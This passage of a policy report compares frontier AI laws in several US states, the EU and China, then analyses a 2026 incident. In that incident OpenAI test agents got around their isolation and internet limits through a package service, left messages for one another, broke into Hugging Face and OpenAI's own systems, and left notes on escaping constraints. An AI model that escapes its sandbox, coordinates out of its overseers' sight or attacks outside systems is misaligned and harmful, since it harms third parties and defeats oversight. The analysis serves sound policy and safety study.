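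This power may matter more than the shorter deadline. If companies publish frameworks that are too vague, New York can ask for more information without waiting for another law. The act already requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's law requires them only to describe how they approach it. The office must also agree to any change from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. But its express power to add requirements concerns information, so it probably could not make Larkfield adopt a stricter biology threshold.

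New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It includes nothing about the model's safety, although the requirement resembles a license. The state can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one. Illinois has a similar requirement.

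*The Illinois audit.* Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the annual audit as having no equivalent in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives unusually detailed terms for it:

- **Who checks:** The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety.
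- **What they see:** The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
- **Against what standard:** The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act's requirements for frameworks, reports and disclosures, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls.
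- **What they publish:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The access is much better than what the White House accord guarantees. The ban on fees tied to results rules out the most blatant conflict of interest, although an auditor may still be lenient with a client it wants to keep.

The standard is weaker. Larkfield substantially complied with its framework, so an Illinois auditor would have to report that it did. The assessment of internal controls might be more uncomfortable for Larkfield, since the auditor could point out that the head of sales approves the safety tests. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but those standards were written mainly for other subjects. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of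 AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, with little agreement on the key risks.

The state has less access than the auditor. Its attorney general and emergency management agency can ask for the audit report, but the act lets the company redact their copy. If the most serious findings involved trade secrets or security, officials might not learn the details.

Illinois's act gives special whistleblower protection to the same narrow group of employees as California's. It omits California's rules on legal fees and the burden of proof, and creates no private right to sue over violations. A punished whistleblower would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

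### Which states require audits and which only prepare for them

Only Illinois requires frontier developers to have an audit. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies decide how much to use outside assessors, but require companies to disclose what they do. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits of companies' compliance with their own safety protocols, but the enacted version dropped this requirement. According to another California State Assembly analysis, legislators had intended to delay the requirement to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

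California passed two other laws on auditors in 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), with criteria for approving them due by May 1, 2027. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards.

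Virginia is at an earlier stage, having directed a state commission to study auditor licensing and recommend legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider that legislation in early 2027. The article groups Virginia with California and Illinois, though the three states' laws do very different things. In 2027, a frontier developer could still operate in all three states without being audited.

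### California's first year

Of the three laws, only California's was in force during 2026, and much of the evidence of how it worked is confidential. Companies have published frameworks and system cards, and the California Office of Emergency Services' page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives developers a confidential way to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries. The public can't get these reports or summaries through records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that officials could share incident reports with legislators and the governor, but might redact them.

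The first public figures on incidents should come in an anonymized report due on January 1, 2027. The attorney general must start publishing a similar report on whistleblowers at the same time. Until then, people outside government can't tell whether a lack of known reports means companies had no qualifying incidents or failed to report them. The public would be able to see a suit for a civil penalty, but might not see a complaint that officials investigated and dropped.

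In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say they think choices made now will shape California's approach for years. Officials have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports need urgent attention. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends stronger arrangements for evaluating models, more information about serious incidents, and preparation for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI.

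One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works for OpenAI. Their knowledge is useful, but these moves also show how few experts there are for a state to recruit as independent staff.

On September 18, Governor Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to speed up the audit laws and consider mandatory verification. Under the resulting proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would need verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement.

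State standards would close the gap that Larkfield used, and independent testing would give officials evidence that did not come from the company. None of this is law yet. In 2024, Newsom also vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that the governor should have gone with the original. Moses notes that California bills normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to move faster, so rules passed in 2027 might not apply until 2028.

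### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to take control of AI regulation away from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), and Illinois passed its law the following summer. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government needs an act of Congress or a victory in court to override one. The Justice Department has an AI Litigation Task Force whose targets include California's laws, according to Moses, but California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026. Congress had not agreed on federal AI legislation when the White House accord was signed in September.

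Complying with the California, New York and Illinois laws together adds only a modest burden. A company can write one framework for all three, and reporting within 72 hours would meet every ordinary incident deadline. All three set a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Supporters of federal control worry that companies will face a patchwork of rules and that a few states will make policy for the whole country. The patchwork concern would become stronger if California adopted its own safety standards and shutdown orders, because another state could then demand something incompatible.

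The effect of a federal law would depend on what replaced the state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the national standard because it lacks verification. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, it would abolish Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, although New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal system in place of its whole act, but only if that system included independent audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own. Congress could override the Illinois act without meeting this condition.

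SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Several frontier developers work for the federal government, so an agency might be able to weaken parts of the law through contract terms, without an act of Congress or a court ruling.

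## Binding rules in the European Union and China

California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also demand access to a model, order changes and have the model taken off the European market. Chinese officials go further in one respect by reviewing chatbots before public release. But these reviews mainly cover political and other content, so they reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

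### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. All must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities are at or near the frontier and could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

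The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. It sets no minimum revenue, so it would also cover a startup with almost no sales.

The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. This is useful because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

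A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may therefore hear about a model while the developer is still training it. The developer must also:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
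- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and tampering.

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025.

### How the Code of Practice turns duties into steps

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other developers must show it by other means. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

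A signatory first writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates the risks and compares them with limits it has set in its framework. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. By the time it releases the model, it normally has to send the AI Office a report explaining that judgement.

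So far this resembles California's approach, in which the company writes the standard. The fictional developer Larkfield followed a uselessly weak framework and broke no rule in California. But in Europe, the AI Office could conclude that Larkfield had failed to assess and reduce systemic risk, as the Act requires, even though it had kept every promise in its framework. The office would still have to show why 20 questions and a review by the head of sales were inadequate, and it has no past decisions to rely on.

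The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

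Unlike California's law, this covers stolen weights even if nobody has yet been hurt. But the Act itself is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv points out in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

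*When a developer needs an outside evaluator.* Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe or safer.** The developer compares it with a reference model that has already gone through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different dangers.
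- **The developer can't find anyone suitable.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The first exception makes sense for small updates and should rarely help frontier developers. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at exploiting new software flaws, so it would have been unlikely to qualify on cyber risk if OpenAI had compared the two models. The second exception is more worrying because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer could also deter them by offering little time or access, although the AI Office could question whether the developer had searched adequately.

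The evaluators can't stop a release, but the developer must include any available reports from them in what it sends the AI Office, or explain which exception applied.

### Who signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

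Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still obey the Act, but it gave up an accepted way of proving that it does. It also avoided committing to the Code's procedures, including its rule on external evaluators.

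Signing the Code doesn't guarantee public access to a company's safety framework. The Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where they are needed to deal with systemic risk, so the AI Office may receive a framework that outsiders never read. Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute urged to publish a full safety framework, is a full signatory.

### What the AI Office can compel

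For the first year, developers had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. Enforcement began on August 2, and the office now has five main powers:

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
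|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Formal requests for documents and answers | The office has to know what to ask |
| Evaluate a model | Tests by its own staff or independent experts | It needs people with the right skills |
| Require changes | New safeguards or other steps to reduce risk | Ordering safeguards requires an evaluation that raised serious, substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Limits on a model's availability in the EU | It can't retrieve copies of published weights |
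| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The developer must first have a chance to respond |

The European Commission has broad power to evaluate models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to source code, model weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers do. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access voluntarily, but the Commission can demand similar access to a model from a developer that doesn't want to give it.

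Finding independent experts may be harder than securing access for them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have valuable experience from working with the leading companies, but those ties count against them. The rules don't automatically exclude such experts, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence it will give up for experience.

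The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. The US Commerce Department achieved something similar with its private letter to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5, using an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Commission, by contrast, has to find an apparent breach of an AI safety law, which gives the developer a much clearer idea of what it has to respond to.

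Fines are large enough to affect the timing of a release. A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion that could save €20 million by skipping required tests would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, the fine would deter the developer if the chance of getting caught was above about 3.3%. A real fine would depend on how serious the breach was and could be far below the maximum, so the required chance of detection would be higher.

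### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office prefers to start enforcement with technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on September 1 that more than 30 companies had received requests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

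Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It put safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name. It asked these developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

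On September 11, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Commission technology chief Henna Virkkunen discussed the information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU AI Office had questioned the two companies about the summer's break-ins because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's description closely matches the August questions, so the companies may not have received a second set.

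Sending questions is an earlier step than opening proceedings that could lead to a fine, though Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it an investigation. As of early December, there was no publicly known fine, restriction or recall under the Act involving a general-purpose model.

Staffing may explain some of the caution. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, who must assess models from several companies that each employ far more researchers. Questionnaires are a sensible way to decide where to look first, but they depend on the companies' answers. The office will learn more when it starts demanding access and running its own tests.

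The EU also amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus package. The amendment delayed rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that it left the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models in place. Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. That should make it easier to examine a model together with the tools around it, where many of the dangers of agents arise.

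### China's review before public release

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes public chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

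The company tests its model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which examines them before passing the application to the national regulator. Officials can also test the model with their own questions. An application that uses an already registered model goes through a simpler local process. Companies had completed the full process for 302 services by the end of 2024. The official term means "filing," but the process works much more like a license, because a company can't normally launch a public chatbot without completing it.

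A 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks that companies test for, in five groups, including threats to "core socialist values," discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on this document.

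These tests measure content, so a small model with no dangerous skills could fail by discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, while a much more capable model that could find unknown flaws in a bank's software could pass because it handles politics as officials want. Refusing to give instructions for a weapon would satisfy both a content review and a safety review. But a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, or what it might do as an agent.

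The same document does tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that could help people make malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards bodies revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control in more detail, but it is non-binding guidance. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association.

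China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to cover AI, effective January 2026. The new article calls for better risk monitoring and assessment but sets no capability threshold at which a developer must stop.

Since September 2025, companies in China have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users. The labels help people recognize fake videos but don't affect how dangerous the underlying model is.

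The enforcement that Chinese officials publicize also focuses on content and illegal services. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. Regulators can order a company to correct a problem or suspend its service, and can have foreign services blocked. They don't publish the results of security assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever privately held back a model because of its cyber or biological capabilities.

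### Models that stay inside the company

For models on the EU market, a regulator can now reject developers' reasoning and punish them, so "largely self-governed" no longer describes the law well. Developers still choose their own risk limits, run most of the tests and release models without prior approval. In practice, they make nearly all the decisions, and will continue to do so unless the AI Office uses more than questionnaires.

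It is much less certain how the EU AI Act applies to a model that a company in California uses only internally. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the European Commission as saying that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model," from the start of its large pretraining run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, noted that the Act is product legislation whose duties depend on concepts such as placing a product on the market. In Gori's view, experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing.

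Both sides can find support in the Act. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The EU's legislators probably had planned trials in mind, not agents that break out of a laboratory, so whether the break-ins count as such testing is debatable. The Act's introductory notes say that some purely internal uses fall outside the rules, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to them. Judges can use these notes to interpret the Act, but the notes can't create a duty by themselves.

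If the company later releases the model in Europe, the Commission has a strong case for examining how the company managed the risks during development. There is no product to withdraw if the company never releases the model, but the Commission could still ask about it when assessing the company's other products, especially if the model was used to build them. A company with no European business would have little to lose by refusing to answer.

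A regulator's order can come too late even when the model has been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a developer can tell regulators it has shut a model down and switched to another. Pandit suggested clarifying what regulators can require to prevent the next incident, perhaps including restrictions on internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

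China's chatbot rules leave a clearer gap, because they expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could therefore use a powerful model to write code or train its successor without putting the model through the chatbot review. The rules also don't cover an American developer that offers nothing in China. Chinese officials have other laws and considerable informal influence over domestic companies, so a developer there may have less freedom than the published rules allow. But outsiders can't see how officials use that influence, or whether they use it to reduce catastrophic risk.

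## What the 2026 incidents showed about detection, reporting and sanctions

Most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never planned to release. Legal requirements on developers are lightest while a model is used only internally, which is also when outsiders can see the least. The incident was therefore a hard test of the existing checks, from OpenAI's own monitoring to the powers of state officials.

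### From the first message to the first disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and some worked out that Hugging Face might have them. Most already had the correct answer but believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

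The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but during training runs in May they had begun getting around both restrictions by misusing an internal service that supplied software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the package service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the internet access |
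| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but OpenAI lets the run continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashes the service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model carried it out |
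| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

The June 27 alert and the July 7 restart come from CyberScoop, and the other dates from the two companies.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and many credentials. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but they copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other companies.

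From July 13 the agents also attacked OpenAI's own networks, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster. In a separate test, another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

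### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI that sorts real threats from routine noise in its security data. It reported the attack to law enforcement and then told the public. It tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

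Accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out about the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its August report added that an alert on July 19 started the investigation and that OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. But the California Attorney General's Office's November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

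In all the accounts, Hugging Face acted days before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. On OpenAI's timeline, eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker security, OpenAI would have been the only company able to notice.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. Still, many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued, while others refused to take part.

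The test also lacked protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Removing some protections makes sense in a test of maximum ability, but the test environment then has to be much more secure, and OpenAI had judged for itself that it was secure enough.

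Outside testing had already given some warning about the models' abilities. In its July statement, OpenAI cited UK AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. But capability tests do not measure whether the developer can contain the model.

### What OpenAI's staff saw in May

An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know that the agents had built a message board, or how significant it was. They blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages. By July 8 the agents were online again and had a new message board.

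OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the agents: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Each time, people or software detected part of the problem, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests combined these findings. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it could not have acted on a danger that even the people responding to the incident had not recognized.

Reuters reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI, that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. A letter from 15 state attorneys general quotes these reports (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). According to the reports, earlier tests had turned up cases of disconnected monitoring systems. In one case, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

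Employees thus provided useful evidence but could not be relied on to prevent the attack. Whistleblower laws mainly help employees who fear punishment for speaking up. They do much less when one team has seen a warning sign that the people in charge of security have not understood. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect staff who reported problems. Such protection might help investigators learn what had happened, but it would not by itself have connected the two teams.

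OpenAI's new procedures address this failure more directly. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responders who are unsure should therefore pause the activity, whereas in June the run continued. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

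### The incidents that came out later

The Record noted that OpenAI's first statement did not say what data the agents had accessed, how long they had access before anyone detected them, or which software was vulnerable. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, plus "a few" accounts in other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

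By November, many more incidents were known. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state's complaint describes earlier cases at the software repository RubyGems, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation. Agents had also taken data from Australian government websites. OpenAI had warned dozens of organizations that its agents had entered their systems, and some agents had accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

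| OpenAI incident | Found by | Delay before the public learned | Legal duty to report | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days from the break-in to Hugging Face's disclosure, 10 days to OpenAI's | None in California; arguable in the EU | Letter from 15 states, investigation, subpoena and lawsuit |
| Messages and internet access in late May | An OpenAI team | About three months, until the August report | None in California | California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs |
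| Accounts on four other services | OpenAI's review after the attack | About two weeks | None in California | The 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve the records |
| More than 80 losses of control in total | OpenAI and outside organizations | Varied; the total became public on November 16 | Depends on the incident | Part of California's lawsuit |

The 80 cases are probably not equally serious. "Loss of control" could cover anything from one forbidden web request to an attack on another company, and the complaint says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them. The number shows that the Hugging Face failure was not isolated, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the agents did.

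Anthropic also discovered its four cases of unauthorized access to outside systems only when staff reviewed old test records, and their first search missed one. A company can therefore overlook a serious incident in its own logs even when it searches carefully.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that silence from the others did not mean they had none. The number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that never searches its logs will have nothing to disclose and may look safer than one that searches carefully.

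Reporting laws did little to change this. KQED confirmed that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. A broader definition of a reportable incident would help but would not be enough, because deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one. OpenAI went public two days after its July 19 alert, soon enough to meet even a three-day deadline, but about eight weeks after what its staff saw in late May. A company with poor monitoring, or one whose teams do not share what they see, can therefore report very late without clearly missing a deadline.

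### Whether the companies corrected themselves

The developers' defenders can point to much voluntary correction. OpenAI admitted responsibility for an attack that Hugging Face had not publicly traced to it. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed embarrassing details, such as the missed signs in May, and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred." It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings, and let METR and Redwood Research investigate the models' behavior and publish their own report.

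OpenAI also took steps that set back its own work. It deactivated and encrypted the internal model, moved staff to security and alignment, and paused reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release. No regulator had ordered these steps, and one might have taken months to understand the problem well enough to order the right changes.

The less favorable reading is that outsiders learned mainly what OpenAI chose to tell them, at times it chose. OpenAI made its first admission five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, when the police were already involved and keeping quiet would have been risky. The public didn't learn about the signs in May for another month, or the total number of incidents for almost four months, and that number came from a state lawsuit. OpenAI also decided how long its pause would last and when it had done enough to resume training. Clem Delangue, Hugging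 Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's collaboration but called for "radical transparency," according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Both readings are partly right. OpenAI seems to have been good at fixing faults once it understood them, but it was much worse at noticing them. Outsiders had no reliable way to find out how many faults there were. Self-correction is a weak check if it starts only after a victim complains, because a more capable model could do irreversible damage before anyone knows there is something to correct.

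The incident might also make companies more secretive. OpenAI conceded in its report that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and opposing lawyers can quote that in court. A rival's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. This is a good argument for mandatory incident reports, so that a candid company does not take on legal risks that a secretive one avoids.

### What a court can do that an evaluator cannot

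On August 3, within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, the attorneys general of 15 states told the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and complaints about safeguards. They warned that a court could penalize OpenAI for failing to keep evidence. They also asked it to stop all evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely.

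The last request has a drawback, because without such tests OpenAI might underestimate how dangerous a model is and release it with weaker safeguards. The states' wording allowed OpenAI to move the tests to a more secure environment, which is better than abandoning them.

The letter was only a request, but subpoenas followed. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear in August as part of an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident the same month. It served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

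California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about how safely it tested its models. Both claims rest on laws much older than the state's frontier AI act. Bonta is asking the court to order a stop to the harm, make OpenAI surrender any money it gained unlawfully, and fine it $2,500 per violation.

The fines would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted one for each of 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users (a hypothetical figure). Court orders could matter more than the fines, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models and make it answer to a judge if it broke the new rules.

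A court differs from an outside evaluator in several practical ways:

- **Evidence:** An evaluator sees what its contract allows. A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath.
- **Remedies:** An evaluator can recommend a safeguard. A court can order one, or stop an activity, and punish disobedience.
- **Money:** An evaluator cannot fine a company or compensate its victims. A court can do both.
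- **Publicity:** A company can redact an evaluator's report. It has less control over what a plaintiff puts in a public complaint, which is how the figure of 80 came out.

These powers take effort to use. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, OpenAI initially gave the state's investigators less than it voluntarily gave METR and Redwood. But unlike an evaluator, which can only complain or leave, the state can ask a judge to force disclosure.

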